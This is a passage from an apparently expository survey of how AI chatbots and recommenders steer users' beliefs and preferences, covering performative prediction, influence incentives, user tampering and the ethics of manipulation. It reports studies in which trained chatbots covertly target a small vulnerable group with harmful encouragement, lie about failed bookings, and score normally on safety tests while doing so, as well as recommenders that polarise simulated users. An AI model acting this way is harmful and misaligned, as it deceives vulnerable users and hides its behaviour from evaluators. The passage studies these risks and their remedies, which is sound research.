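The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. Every user in these runs rewarded it, which is unrealistic, especially for people seeking help with a personal problem. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the personal-problem runs with a mixture of users. Most gave a thumbs-up to sound advice, and a minority gave one to harmful encouragement. Even when the minority was 2% of users, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group while giving the others appropriate advice.

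The chatbot could tell the groups apart because each conversation began with background about the user. This background implied that the vulnerable users were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot, and that the others were independent. The targeting still emerged when the researchers removed the statement that the vulnerable users were gullible, so other differences in the background were enough for the chatbot to target them.

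The objective explains why such a small group is worth targeting. If *v* is the share of vulnerable users, the average rating is

(1 − v) · (rating from most users) + v · (rating from vulnerable users).

A chatbot that treats everyone alike has to trade one term against the other, and with *v* at 0.02 it would score best by ignoring the vulnerable group. If it can recognise that group, it can maximise each term separately, so any gain from the 2% raises its score without losing anything from the 98%. The personalisation that makes a chatbot more useful to most people also makes this targeting possible.

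The harm is hard to find when a chatbot targets only a small share of users. If 2% of users are affected, a random sample of 100 conversations has a 13% chance of including none of theirs. On standard tests for flattery and toxic language, the chatbot trained with 2% vulnerable users scored the same as the original model, probably because the test questions lack the cues that set off the behaviour.

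Adding standard safety examples did little to reduce the behaviour, even when they made up 75% of the training data, although it improved the chatbot's scores on the safety tests. The researchers also had another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before each round of training, which often helped. In the booking task, however, this filtering led the chatbot to stop lying about the booking and talk people out of travelling instead, which is harder to detect.

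All the users in this study were simulated, and the researchers decided in advance that some of them would reward harmful advice. The results therefore show what training does if such users exist, but not how common they are. The booking task needs a weaker assumption, because users can't see whether a chatbot's booking has failed, and any of them might reward a convincing lie before discovering the failure.

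Evidence from real people supports part of the finding. Williams and colleagues cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which models trained on human ratings became better at convincing people that wrong answers were right. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered users too much. The company later said that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that the update's changes had together weakened the signal that had limited flattery. Neither case involved targeting a small group, so the evidence for that result still comes from simulations.

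### Forecasts that help to make themselves true

Both kinds of error concern how well the predictor captures people's behaviour. In performative prediction, acting on a forecast changes that behaviour. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) introduced the idea to machine learning, and a small example adapted from theirs shows how it affects retraining.

Suppose a video site has equal numbers of cooking fans and other visitors. With a neutral display, 70% of the fans and 30% of the others would watch a cooking video. The site shows the video more prominently to people with a higher forecast. For every 10 points by which a forecast exceeds 50%, the person's chance of watching rises by 2 points, and forecasts below 50% lower it in the same way. For a fan with forecast *f*, the chance of watching is therefore

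70% + 0.2 × (f − 50%).

The site trains its first model on records from before it used forecasts, so the model predicts 70% for fans. Once the site acts on that forecast, 74% of them watch. If an engineer retrains the model on the new records, it predicts 74%, which raises the real figure to 74.8%, and so on. The error in the table is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting 1 for watching and 0 for not watching. It is the same for both groups.

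| Model in use | Forecast for fans | Fans who watch | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model, before the site acts on it | 70% | 70% | 0.210 |
| First model, in use | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| Retrained once | 74% | 74.8% | 0.189 |
| Retrained many times | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| Model with the lowest possible error in use | 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.183 |

At 75% the forecast and the outcome agree, and further retraining changes nothing. This is a stable point, meaning a model that fits the data people generate while it is in use at least as well as any other model would. In the notation used earlier for learning and steering, a model θ* is stable if

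θ* = the θ that minimises Risk(θ, D(θ*)).

At the stable point, the forecast is exactly right on average and its error is lower than before launch, but the display accounts for five of the 75 percentage points. An inspector couldn't tell this from the records, which would look the same if 75% of fans had always wanted to watch and the display had no effect. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers because the data at such a point can't contradict the model.

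An inspector can tell the two explanations apart only if the site treats similar people differently. If it showed the neutral display to some randomly chosen fans, 70% of them would watch, which would reveal the five-point effect. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner stress that the site must also record the forecast it acted on for each person. When forecasts are a smooth, deterministic function of a person's history, it may be impossible to tell from the records whether the history or the forecast caused the behaviour. Koster and colleagues' virtual players were less exposed to this problem because they learned from the offers of several different planners.

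Retraining does not always settle as it does here. According to *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), it is guaranteed to reach a single stable point if the error function is smooth and strongly curved and changing the model changes people's behaviour by less than a certain amount, but not otherwise. Neural networks generally fail the curvature condition, so a real system might keep shifting from one round to the next. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) describes a method that does not require small changes to a model to have small effects on people. It looks for a stable mixture of models, from which the operator picks one at random, and needs exponentially fewer deployments than an earlier method that also lacked this requirement. That would spare people many rounds of experiments, but a stable mixture can hide steering just as a single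 stable model can.

The last row of the table shows a different danger. The model with the lowest error predicts that 83.3% of fans will watch, but only 76.7% do. It still has a lower error than the stable model because it pushes the fans' behaviour further from 50%, where outcomes are hardest to forecast. Ordinary retraining would not find this model, but a firm that launched several models and kept the one with the lowest error would favour it, even if the firm did not mean to steer anyone.

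### Whether steering makes people more predictable

Stuart Russell argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* that social media algorithms learn to manipulate people into clicking more predictably because they maximise clicks over the long term. He states this as a fact about existing platforms but doesn't present a test of it.

A forecaster can, in principle, reduce its error by influencing the outcome it predicts. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, gives an extreme example in which an event's probability always ends up within one percentage point of the forecast announced. A forecaster who announces about 50% will be right on average, but the forecast is useless for telling which events will happen, and its squared error is about 0.25. Announcing 0% or 100% makes the event almost impossible or almost certain, and the error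 falls to 0.01. Perdomo also proves that forecasts which are right on average are always achievable, however strongly they affect outcomes, so being right on average is no evidence that a forecaster has not influenced what people do.

Russell's claim, however, concerns systems that maximise clicks, and those gain from predictability only indirectly. If a person clicks on half of all political items and half of all cooking items, a site gets a click half the time whatever it shows them. If their tastes then shift so that they click on 90% of political items and 10% of cooking items, their average interest is unchanged, but a site that shows them only politics now gets a click 90% of the time. A controller that plans far enough ahead could gain by producing such a shift, whereas one that optimises only the next click would not gain from it, although it might cause one by accident.

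More clicks can also make people harder to predict. Few people open any given notification, so a forecaster who always says "no click" is nearly always right. If steering raises the rate from 2% to 10%, that forecaster is wrong five times as often. In Dezfouli and colleagues' laboratory experiments, the effect on predictability depended on the controller's objective. The controller for the choice task led people to favour one square, which made their clicks easier to guess. The controller for the response task caused extra mistakes, so anyone who expected a correct response every time would have been wrong more often.

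Some predictions become wrong because people act on them. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give the example of a traffic service that predicts a clear road and so sends drivers onto it. A warning that a pupil may drop out of school should also prove wrong if the school responds with effective help. Acting on predictions therefore does not always make people more predictable. Whether it does so on social media depends on the controller's objective and how far ahead it plans.

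How much a firm can reduce its prediction error by steering users also depends on its platform's reach. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner define performative power as the largest average change that a firm could cause in its users' data by changing its algorithm. They show that, under certain conditions, this power sets an upper limit on how much the firm can reduce its error by steering instead of learning. A small site whose users spend most of their time elsewhere can't do much to make them predictable, whatever its objective.

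To test whether steering makes people more predictable, researchers could randomly assign them to a steered or an unsteered feed for several months, train a separate predictor on equal amounts of data from each group, and compare the errors on new choices. Rising accuracy on a platform alone would not show this, because a predictor also improves as it collects more data. Both groups would have to make the new choices from the same varied range of options, because someone whose feed contains only politics will look predictable while the feed lasts, even if their tastes haven't changed. None of the experiments described so far made this comparison.

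## How steering changes what people want, and how objectives can discourage it

A site can get more clicks if its visitors' tastes narrow, as in the example of the political and cooking items. A change in tastes that results from contact with the system is a *preference shift*. A controller has an *influence incentive* when changing a person raises its score, even if nobody asked for the change. Whether it has this incentive depends largely on how far ahead it plans and whether its score is based on people's preferences before or after the change.

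### When changing a person pays

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, describe an AI system that can either show a man named Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Seeing one turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist, but he returns to his original state of mind if the system then does nothing. Bob rates the system's actions very differently in the two states.

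| Bob's state of mind | System does nothing | System shows a conspiracy theory |
|---|---|---|
| Original | +10 | −100 |
| Conspiracy theorist | −100 | +100 |

Suppose that the score at each step comes from the preferences Bob has at that moment. Over *H* steps, a system that always does nothing earns 10H. A system that always shows him conspiracy theories earns −100 the first time and 100 each time after that, or

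−100 + 100(H − 1).

A controller's horizon is the number of steps it plans for. With a horizon of two, doing nothing scores 20 and conspiracy theories score 0. With a horizon of three, conspiracy theories score 100 and doing nothing scores 30, and each further step widens the gap by 90.

Some controllers have no fixed horizon and multiply a score *i* steps ahead by γⁱ, as Twitter's notification system did. Conspiracy theories then give the higher total if −100 + 100γ/(1 − γ) is greater than 10/(1 − γ), which holds when γ is above 0.55. In both versions, the system only has to find the sequence of actions with the highest total, and that sequence happens to change Bob. The system doesn't need any aim concerning his beliefs.

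Reinforcement learning usually models a task as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, the probabilities T of moving between states, and one reward function R. Carroll and colleagues extend this to a dynamic-reward Markov decision process,

⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩.

θ is the person's "cognitive state", which covers preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how they judge an outcome, and Θ is the set of such states the person could reach. T now gives the probabilities of the person's next state as well as the world's, and each θ has its own reward function, R_θ. In an ordinary decision process, the best policy is the one with the highest expected total reward. In the extended version, there may be no policy that is best under every R_θ, so the designer has to decide which reward functions should count.

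In the paper, a system influences the person if θ develops differently than it would have if the system had always done nothing. An objective creates an influence incentive if every optimal policy for it influences the person.

Freezing the predictor does not remove the incentive, because it fixes only the predictor's parameters, and the simulated person's state can still change. Dezfouli and colleagues' controller changed that state to get simulated people to keep choosing the target.

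### Whose preferences current training serves

When a recommender is trained by reinforcement learning to maximise clicks, each click reflects the user's preferences at that moment. Carroll and colleagues therefore classify the recommender as serving "real-time" preferences, the case in which influencing the user increases the system's reward.

Chatbot developers commonly ask people to compare finished replies, then train the model towards the ones they prefer. People judge the replies after being influenced by them, so this method comes closest to serving their final preferences. It rewards a reply that flatters the reader or hides a problem, as long as the reader ends up satisfied. Williams and colleagues trained a chatbot to earn a thumbs-up, and it learned to lie about failed bookings for much the same reason.

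A developer can also learn a model of someone's preferences first and then train the system against that fixed model for many steps, so that the system serves the preferences the person started with. If a therapy chatbot were trained this way for a client who endorsed unhealthy patterns of thought, it could keep encouraging those patterns past the point when the client might have begun to question them.

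These matches are approximate because real training methods differ in their details. The paper compares eight objectives in all. The last column below applies each one to Bob, who starts in his original state of mind. The horizon is long unless the objective sets a short one.

| Objective | Preferences that score each step | What the system does to Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those he has at that step | Shows conspiracy theories |
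| Final reward | Those he has at the end | Shows them, even with a horizon of one |
| Initial reward | Those he had at the start | Nothing |
| Natural shifts reward | Those he would have had if the system had done nothing | Nothing |
| Constrained real-time reward | Those he has at that step, but the system may not alter how they develop | Nothing |
| Myopic reward | Those he has now, counting one step only | Nothing |
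| Privileged reward | One set that the designers consider correct | Depends on the set |
| ParetoUD | Every set he could come to have, each of which must rate the system at least as highly as inaction | Nothing |

### Why none of the eight works everywhere

Five of the objectives do not steer Bob towards conspiracy theories, but two of those avoid it only because he starts out uninterested in them. If he is already a conspiracy theorist at the start, a system using either initial reward or myopic reward keeps showing him the material. Under initial reward, the system serves his initial preferences, so it will even turn him back into a conspiracy theorist if he recovers for some unrelated reason. Carroll and colleagues call this "lock-in". Updating the preference model from time to time may not fix it, because a locked-in Bob will say that he wants more of the same.

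In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) lists lock-in and manipulation among the risks of fitting a model to each user, but argues that limits on personalisation can keep them manageable. Bob's case shows why such limits would matter. An accurate model of Bob as he is now would keep showing him conspiracy theories, which a model of the average user would not do.

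An assistant that serves someone's initial preferences can also push the person away from them. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. The assistant encourages him to become one. He then hates the life, but the assistant keeps him in it because its actions are still scored by his original preferences. The natural shifts reward gives the same result, since Derek would have kept the ambition if the assistant had done nothing.

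The more cautious objectives rule out too much. Constrained real-time reward forbids any change in how a person's preferences develop, including changes the person would welcome. ParetoUD (UD stands for "unambiguous desirability") allows influence only if all the person's possible selves judge the system at least as good as inaction. It also requires a policy that can't be improved for one self without making it worse for another. When those selves disagree strongly, inaction may be the only policy that meets this standard.

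Another example shows a drawback of discouraging steering. Diana is tired and on the sofa, and an AI trainer can either nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. While she is tired she doesn't want nudges, but once she is energised she is glad of them. The scores are the same as in Bob's case, so the five objectives that protect Bob also stop the trainer from nudging Diana. The two that lead the system to make Bob a conspiracy theorist lead the trainer to nudge her. Many people would want the system to leave Bob alone and nudge Diana, but no formula that depends only on these scores can do both. Designers could choose by hand which preferences to privilege in each case, but a general assistant or a social media feed encounters far too many cases for that, and which preferences have moral authority is an ethical question anyway.

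The paper proves that a single reward function can always take Bob's state of mind into account by treating it as part of the state of the world. But someone must first decide how much each version of Bob counts, so this method does not avoid the choice.

The examples are tiny and use hand-picked numbers, so they show that each objective can fail but not how often it would. The examples also assume that the designer knows every preference a person could have and what would happen if the system did nothing. Carroll and colleagues argue that this assumption strengthens their conclusion, because even perfect knowledge would not resolve the disagreement between a person's earlier and later selves.

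### A recommender that learned to polarise its users

An incentive matters only if a controller finds it. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) tested this with simulated users. The recommender made 30 recommendations to each user, each time choosing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and its objective was clicks. A "strong left" user began with a 40% chance of clicking a left-wing article and a 10% chance for each of the others. Whenever a user saw an article from the opposing side, they became more likely to click articles from their own side, up to a limit of 75%. The researchers based this rule on studies in which exposure to opposing views made people more partisan.

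The recommender was trained with Q-learning, here meaning the method for training controllers, not the model of human choice with the same name. With left-wing users, it used roughly the first quarter of the session to identify their preferences. In the second quarter it showed them mostly right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked, and in the second half mostly left-wing articles, which they now clicked more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It did not steer centrists, because the simulation gave it no way to change them. The same three phases appeared with users it had not encountered in training.

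Kasirzadeh and Evans call this "user tampering" and give a test for it. A recommender exploits tampering if, in some situation, its recommendation differs from what it would have recommended after the same training in a world where recommendations could not change preferences. A developer can run this test in a simulator by switching off the effect of recommendations on preferences and training again, but nobody can switch off that effect in real users.

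Tampering brought surprisingly little benefit. A crude policy that recommended at random for ten steps, and then stuck with whichever source had done best, earned similar rewards. This is probably because the two approaches bring similar numbers of clicks. By rough arithmetic, showing a strong-left user only left-wing articles would bring 30 × 0.4 = 12 clicks on average, while tampering would bring 11.25 from fifteen recommendations at the 75% limit, plus a few from the first half. Yet training produced a tampering policy each time the researchers repeated it. A small advantage may therefore be enough for training to produce a controller that tampers, although in this case the designers had built in the opportunity.

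### Lasting changes among real users

A lasting change in behaviour on a real platform does not by itself show that people's preferences have changed. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) reports a large field experiment on a short-video platform that tested a "sleep reminder" campaign meant to reduce late-night use. The campaign instead increased late-night engagement by 14.75% and overall use by 2.18%, and the effects lasted for weeks after the experiment ended.

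The researchers offer an explanation for this that does not require users' tastes to have changed, though it could look as if they had. In their account, the campaign made the recommender try content it would not otherwise have shown, people's responses revealed a strong existing demand, and the recommender updated what it showed them. To test whether tastes changed, an experimenter could give the campaign group and a comparison group the same feed afterwards and see whether they still chose differently.

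Two persuasion experiments measured attitudes directly and found little lasting change. Velez and colleagues' covert chatbot hardly moved opinions, and most of the effect that Hackenburg and colleagues measured had faded when they contacted people again months later. Fading weakens the incentive to influence people, because the controller benefits from the change for less time before it has to influence them again.

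These findings do not rule out that recommenders shift people's preferences. Both persuasion studies concerned political opinions, which may be harder to change than a taste for a kind of video, and neither system had learned from months of clicks which changes in preference increased engagement.

### Shortening the planning horizon

If changing a person worsens a controller's results now and improves them only later, a controller that optimises only for the next response has no incentive to make the change. This safeguard works for Bob in his original state of mind. It assumes that influence takes time to improve results and that training actually ignores future results, and either assumption can fail.

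Carroll and colleagues distinguish three effects of a longer horizon. It allows kinds of influence that take many steps, and it leaves more time to make up for any reward lost along the way, but it also brings delayed harm into the calculation. On the second effect, they prove a result for simple cases in which the person can change once and never change back. If the average score per step is higher after the change than it could ever be without it, a long enough horizon makes the change worthwhile under real-time reward.

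Clickbait illustrates the third effect. Suppose a misleading headline brings three clicks today and ordinary news brings two. After one misleading headline, however, readers trust the site less and give it one click a day whatever it shows. A controller that counts only today's clicks picks the misleading headline, but over a week, ordinary news brings 14 clicks and starting with clickbait brings nine. Avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

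A system may pursue longer-term rewards even when its developer wants it to consider only the short term. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested this with a small game in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. At each step, an agent either cooperates or defects. Cooperating lowers its reward by 0.5 at that step and raises its reward at the next step by 1. Always cooperating averages 0 per step, compared with −0.5 for always defecting, but an agent that considers only the present reward should defect. Agents trained in the ordinary way to maximise present reward did defect.

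The researchers then added an outer layer of selection called population-based training, which trains many copies of an agent side by side and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, cooperation often spread. Agents that happened to cooperate benefited from their own earlier cooperation, so they scored well and the outer layer copied them, although no single agent was trained to optimise for anything beyond the present step.

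This happened even when selection took place after every step, because an agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated on the previous step and is now being rewarded for that. Q-learning set to ignore future rewards also ended up cooperating in three of five runs without an outer layer, apparently because of the same correlation.

Firms select in a similar way when they test several versions of a recommender on live users and keep the one with the best results. In a month-long test, the winner may be the version that changed its users most profitably, even if each version optimises only the next click.

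Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender whose users became more interested in the topics it showed them, and were more likely to return if they liked what they saw and less likely if they didn't. With population-based training, predictions became accurate sooner and users' interests drifted faster and further. The mix of users also changed faster, usually until a single type dominated. A recommender can therefore raise its score without changing anyone's mind, by losing the people it predicts badly. The extra drift appeared only among recommenders that were right more than 60% of the time, so tests of less accurate recommenders may miss it.

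The proposed remedy, context swapping, moves each copy of the system to a different group of users at every step, so that the benefits of influencing one group go to whichever copy comes next. This brought cooperation in the small game down almost to the ordinary level, but it did not work well in the news simulation.

### Estimating a shift and penalising it

Another approach keeps the long horizon but penalizes the controller for the preference shifts it causes. The developer must then forecast how people's preferences would develop under a recommender that nobody has used yet. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) make these forecasts from records of the items each user was offered and the item they picked.

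Preferences don't appear in such records, so the method infers them. A neural network takes a user's history and outputs a set of possible current preferences, each with a probability. An assumed rule for how people choose then uses these preferences to give each item on the next menu a probability. Training adjusts the network until the items people picked get high probabilities. To forecast the effect of a new recommender, the developer has the recommender offer a menu, uses the network to simulate the user's choice, adds that choice to the history and repeats.

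The forecast needs a standard of comparison. The researchers use the preferences that people would develop under a recommender that picks items at random, which they treat as an approximation to having no recommender. They also use people's initial preferences. The new objective is the expected sum over time of

r(uₜ) + ν₁ · r(u₀) + ν₂ · r(uₜ^random).

Each *r* is the value of the item the user picked. In the first term, that value is based on the user's preferences at that moment, in the second on their initial preferences, and in the third on the preferences they would have had under the random recommender. The weights ν₁ and ν₂ were both 1 in the experiments. A controller that gets clicks only by changing users' preferences scores well on the first term and badly on the other two. Including the last two terms amounts to penalising the differences between them and the first.

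The researchers tested the method only on simulated users. They designed these users to behave more predictably in some regions of preference space than in others, so that a controller would do better by moving users there. The figures below are the average totals for controllers trained by reinforcement learning directly on these users.

| Preferences used to judge the chosen items | Without penalty | With penalty |
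|---|---|---|
| Those the users had at that moment | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Their initial preferences | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Those expected under a random recommender | −1.09 | 4.57 |

Without the penalty, users engaged with items that they would initially have valued at about zero. The penalty reduced the gap between the first and third rows from 8.58 to 0.71, but it also lowered engagement by about 30%. Carroll and colleagues describe this loss as slight, though few commercial platforms would accept it willingly.

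A firm would have to rely on the learned network instead of users' true preferences. Controllers trained on the network and then tested on the simulated users gave similar results, with a 14% loss of engagement. The network worked less well for measurement, estimating the gap at 3.53 for the unpenalised controller in the table when the true figure was 8.58. It still ranked the penalised controller as better, so it may be more useful for comparing recommenders than for certifying that one has little effect.

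The choice of a random feed as the baseline is also open to question, because people without a recommender would search, ask friends or go elsewhere. The penalty applies to good changes as well as bad ones, so a recommender that led a user to discover a love of opera would be penalised for it. The researchers accept this out of caution. They define a set of changes that they trust and treat all others as suspect.

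### Withholding credit for changing the person

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes removing any reward the controller would get from changing a person's state of mind, rather than penalising the change. The method starts from a causal diagram. One path runs from the controller's action through ordinary features of the world, such as which article is on the screen, to the reward. A second path runs from the action through the person's state of mind to the reward. The controller has an incentive to control the state of mind only if this second path exists.

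In reality it usually does exist, so the method removes it from the scoring. For each action *a*, the developer calculates

score(a) = U(a, Z_default),

where *U* is the total reward and Z_default is the state of mind the person would have had if the controller had taken some default action instead. The action still affects everything else in the calculation. Applied to Bob, with inaction as the default, every conspiracy theory scores −100 however long the horizon, because his original preferences judge them all. In this case the method coincides with natural shifts reward.

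The paper uses a robot fetching an ice cream to illustrate a controller that responds to changes without having any incentive to cause them. The long way round scores 1 because the ice cream melts. The short way would score 10, but a person is standing on the path. An ordinary controller pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. If the scoring holds the person's position fixed, pushing gains nothing, so the robot goes the long way round. It still takes the short way if the person falls in by accident.

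Designers can set the default by simulating how the person would develop under a policy the designers trust, writing a rule for how people usually change, or holding the person's state where it is now. In the news simulation that Krueger and colleagues had built, all three methods slowed the drift in users' preferences without meaningfully reducing accuracy, and they added less than 15% to training time.

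These objectives did not stop preferences from drifting, though. The simulated users became more interested in whatever they saw, so even random recommendations caused some drift, and accurate ones caused more by showing people the same topics repeatedly. Farquhar and colleagues therefore state a condition they call stability, that side effects nobody is optimising for are unlikely to do harm. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since people meet influences from many directions. The condition fails if the content a person finds most interesting also radicalises them, because a recommender with no incentive to radicalise anyone would still do so.

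The calculation also requires a correct diagram and some way to observe states of mind. Beyond a single step, experiments cannot generally determine the score, because the experimenter would need to see the world develop as if the action had happened while the person developed as if it had not. A simulator can calculate both, but the method is then only as reliable as the simulator's predictor.

Holding preferences fixed creates a further difficulty, which Kasirzadeh and Evans raise about a similar proposal. If a user becomes interested in politics for their own reasons, a recommender scored against an old model of their tastes will keep showing them too little political content. Updating the model solves that problem, but the updated model will also include any changes in taste that the recommender caused.

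Someone also has to decide which parts of a person the scoring should protect. A tutoring system gets no reward for teaching if its designers protect all of a pupil's beliefs. But if they leave beliefs about the subject unprotected, the system can teach it badly in any way that raises its score.

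## When steering people is wrong

Designers who decide which beliefs and preferences a controller may change need a view of when changing them is wrong. Philosophers have mostly approached this through the idea of manipulation. In *Manipulation, Welfare, and Dignity*, the legal scholar Sunstein (2016) advises asking separately what manipulation is, what is wrong with it, and when it might be justified anyway. People easily merge these questions because calling an act manipulative usually implies that it is wrong.

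The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) gives the example of an interrogator who manipulates a captured terrorist into revealing where she has hidden a bomb. Few people would think this wrong on balance. The entry describes a plausible middle position that includes a presumption against manipulation. The presumption does not apply in some settings, such as games in which players misdirect each other. Elsewhere, a strong enough reason can outweigh it, but getting the same result without manipulation would still have been better. On this position, anyone defending manipulative steering has to show that the goal justifies the manipulation and that no more honest method would have worked.

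### Influence that people cannot see

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence, meaning influence that people aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. Manipulation can cost people money, but the paper argues that the deeper harm is to their autonomy, the capacity to govern their own lives. People who don't know about an attempt to influence them can't take it into account, as they could if it were open, so they carry out someone else's plan while believing the decision is their own.

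On this view, well-meant influence can still be manipulative. Suppose a woman thinks she drinks too much, and her friends secretly arrange for her to come across articles about the calories in alcohol. They have manipulated her, even if she drinks less and is glad of it.

Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, argues that manipulation can also happen in the open. In one example, from the philosopher Moti Gorin, a recovering alcoholic and a colleague are competing for a promotion. The colleague drinks in front of her, offers her drinks and describes how pleasant drinking is, without hiding why. She relapses and loses the promotion. In another example, a marketing expert approaching 30 sees more and more advertisements for baby products. She knows exactly how the targeting works and still begins to doubt her decision not to have children.

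Defenders of the hidden-influence view reply that open temptation is coercion if it is irresistible, and that a person who gives in to resistible temptation has simply acted on bad reasons. The colleague's case seems to fit neither description. He wears down a resolution that the woman still endorses, without removing her options or offering her a reason to drink.

Klenk also objects that the hidden-influence view makes manipulation depend on how alert the target is. Velez and colleagues gave their covert chatbot the same kind of hidden instructions for thousands of people, and some of them seem to have noticed. On a strict reading, the chatbot manipulated only those who didn't notice. That puts part of the burden on the victims, and it suggests teaching the public to be more watchful when changing the chatbot may be the better remedy. Counting attempts at hidden influence as manipulation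 would avoid this problem, but it would not resolve the example of the colleague.

### Influence that leads people astray

*Manipulative Actions* (Noggle, 1996) describes manipulation as leading someone astray by adjusting their "psychological levers": beliefs, desires and emotions. Each has an ideal setting. Beliefs should be true, and people should attend to the relevant ones. Desires should match what a person believes they have most reason to do. Emotions should suit the situation and draw attention to what matters in it. On this account, a person acts manipulatively when they try to move someone further from these ideals.

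This covers cases where nobody lies. Noggle gives the example of a story about the psychologist B. F. Skinner, whose students supposedly paid attention to him only when he stepped towards the door, until he was lecturing from the hallway. They had given him a desire he had no reason for. The choice between two squares works in much the same way, except that the reward is smiley faces instead of attention.

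For Noggle, the direction of the influence matters more than the method. Describing a famine vividly so that a listener gives it proper weight is not manipulation, even though it appeals to emotion. It is also not manipulation when a therapist uses conditioning to help a patient want what they already see reason to want.

On Noggle's account, whether influence is manipulative depends on what the influencer believes to be ideal. He chose this standard to match lying, since a person who says something false but believes it hasn't lied. The philosopher Gillian Brock asked him about an advertiser who uses non-rational methods to sell a product he believes in. Noggle answers that the advertiser isn't manipulating people, just as a sincere flat-earther isn't lying, although the advertiser may be doing wrong in some other way.

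The answer is consistent, but it is a serious weakness when the influencer is a company. A team that believes in its product could train a controller to sell it by any effective means without counting as manipulative. Outsiders would also struggle to prove manipulation, because they would have to know what the team thought was good for its customers. Noggle accepts that this makes manipulation hard to detect, and suggests that the norm against it should work mainly through people's consciences. Some philosophers avoid the problem by using objective ideals, under which a sincere influencer can manipulate by mistake.

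Nagging and peer pressure are also hard for this account to explain, because they needn't give anyone a false belief or an unsuitable emotion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Noggle later argued (2025) that such pressure succeeds when the target gives in against their own better judgement, which is itself a mistake. This would also explain what the colleague does to the recovering alcoholic. Whether all pressure works this way is still in dispute.

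### Influence that bypasses deliberation

In *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, Sunstein (2015) proposed that influence is manipulative to the extent that it does not sufficiently engage people's capacity for reflection and deliberation. He gives the example of officials who warn that the risk of dying from heart disease will triple if people don't change their behaviour, when the increase is from 1 in 100,000 to 3 in 100,000. The statement is true, but its wording is meant to alarm. Sunstein counts this as mild manipulation, which might be justified if it saved many lives. A controller that searched among true statements for the one with the largest predicted effect would probably choose the same wording.

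Barnhill (2016) objects that manipulation does not always work by undermining deliberation, because some of the responses it exploits should not be deliberate. For example, a seducer can manipulate someone into falling in love, but the victim's failure to reason it through can't be what makes this wrong.

How much a person deliberates can't always show whether they are being manipulated. *Defining Manipulation* (Sunstein, 2025) describes a girl who cries on hearing that her mother can't come to the school play. If the tears are real, the mother learns something she ought to consider, but if the girl is pretending, she is manipulating her mother. The mother may deliberate just as little in both cases.

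Sunstein largely concedes the point. He now offers eight versions of a definition of manipulation, based on influence or trickery that fails to respect people's capacity for reflective choice, and says that none covers every case. He aims to capture the kinds that matter most for law and policy. But the concession is a large one for recommender systems, because hardly anyone deliberates about which video to watch next, and few people would want to. It is therefore unclear how much reflection a video app would have to encourage.

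Klenk's own proposal is to define manipulation as careless influence, which avoids the question of how much deliberation is enough. The manipulator wants someone to do, think or feel something, and chooses a method without caring whether it shows that person any reasons they may have to do so. Many controllers fit this definition. For example, the reward model in the *Science* study of political persuasion scored each reply by its predicted effect on opinion, so a reply that gave people good reasons had no advantage over an equally effective one that didn't.

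But Klenk thinks careless influence is often permissible, for example when parents deal with small children, so we can't use his definition to decide which controllers are acceptable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's summary, the philosopher Shlomo Cohen (2025) thinks manipulation has no strict definition and consists in treating a person more or less like a mechanism. He also argues that most manipulation is harmless, because people constantly use it to smooth over awkwardness. If he is right, comparing a controller to a thermostat shows that the controller manipulates people, but not that it wrongs them.

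### The case for nudging

Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein made the best-known case for steering people in *Nudge* (2008). A nudge changes how options are arranged so that people choose differently, without forbidding any option or significantly changing what it costs. In their standard example, a cafeteria puts fruit at eye level and cake further away. They argue that some arrangement is unavoidable, since something has to be at eye level. A video app likewise has to show some video first. Thaler and Sunstein also argue that a good nudge makes people better off by their own judgement, and that people who disagree can easily avoid it.

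The Stanford Encyclopedia answers the argument from unavoidability with an analogy. Jones is on a subway train so crowded that passengers can't help bumping into one another, and he deliberately bumps a rival for a job out of the door just before it closes. Some bumping was inevitable, but that does not excuse what Jones did. In the same way, an app has to put its videos in some order, but it does not have to choose the order predicted to keep people watching longest.

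The analogy shows that influencing people isn't justified just because some influence is unavoidable, but it doesn't show that influencing them deliberately is wrong. Jones meant to harm his rival. A cafeteria manager who knows that people eat better with fruit at eye level, but arranges the trays at random to avoid influencing anyone, doesn't obviously show them more respect than one who puts the fruit there. Whether nudging is defensible therefore depends on whether it really helps people and leaves them free to choose otherwise.

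### Nudges that adapt to each person

The legal scholar Karen Yeung argues that the defence of ordinary nudges does not apply to systems that learn. In *'Hypernudge'* (2017), she contrasts a fixed arrangement, such as a cafeteria counter, with software that keeps adjusting what it shows each person, based on how they respond and on predictions improved with everyone else's data. Yeung considers these "hypernudges" unobtrusive and very powerful. She also doubts that privacy notices can make them legitimate, because people can't realistically understand what they are agreeing to.

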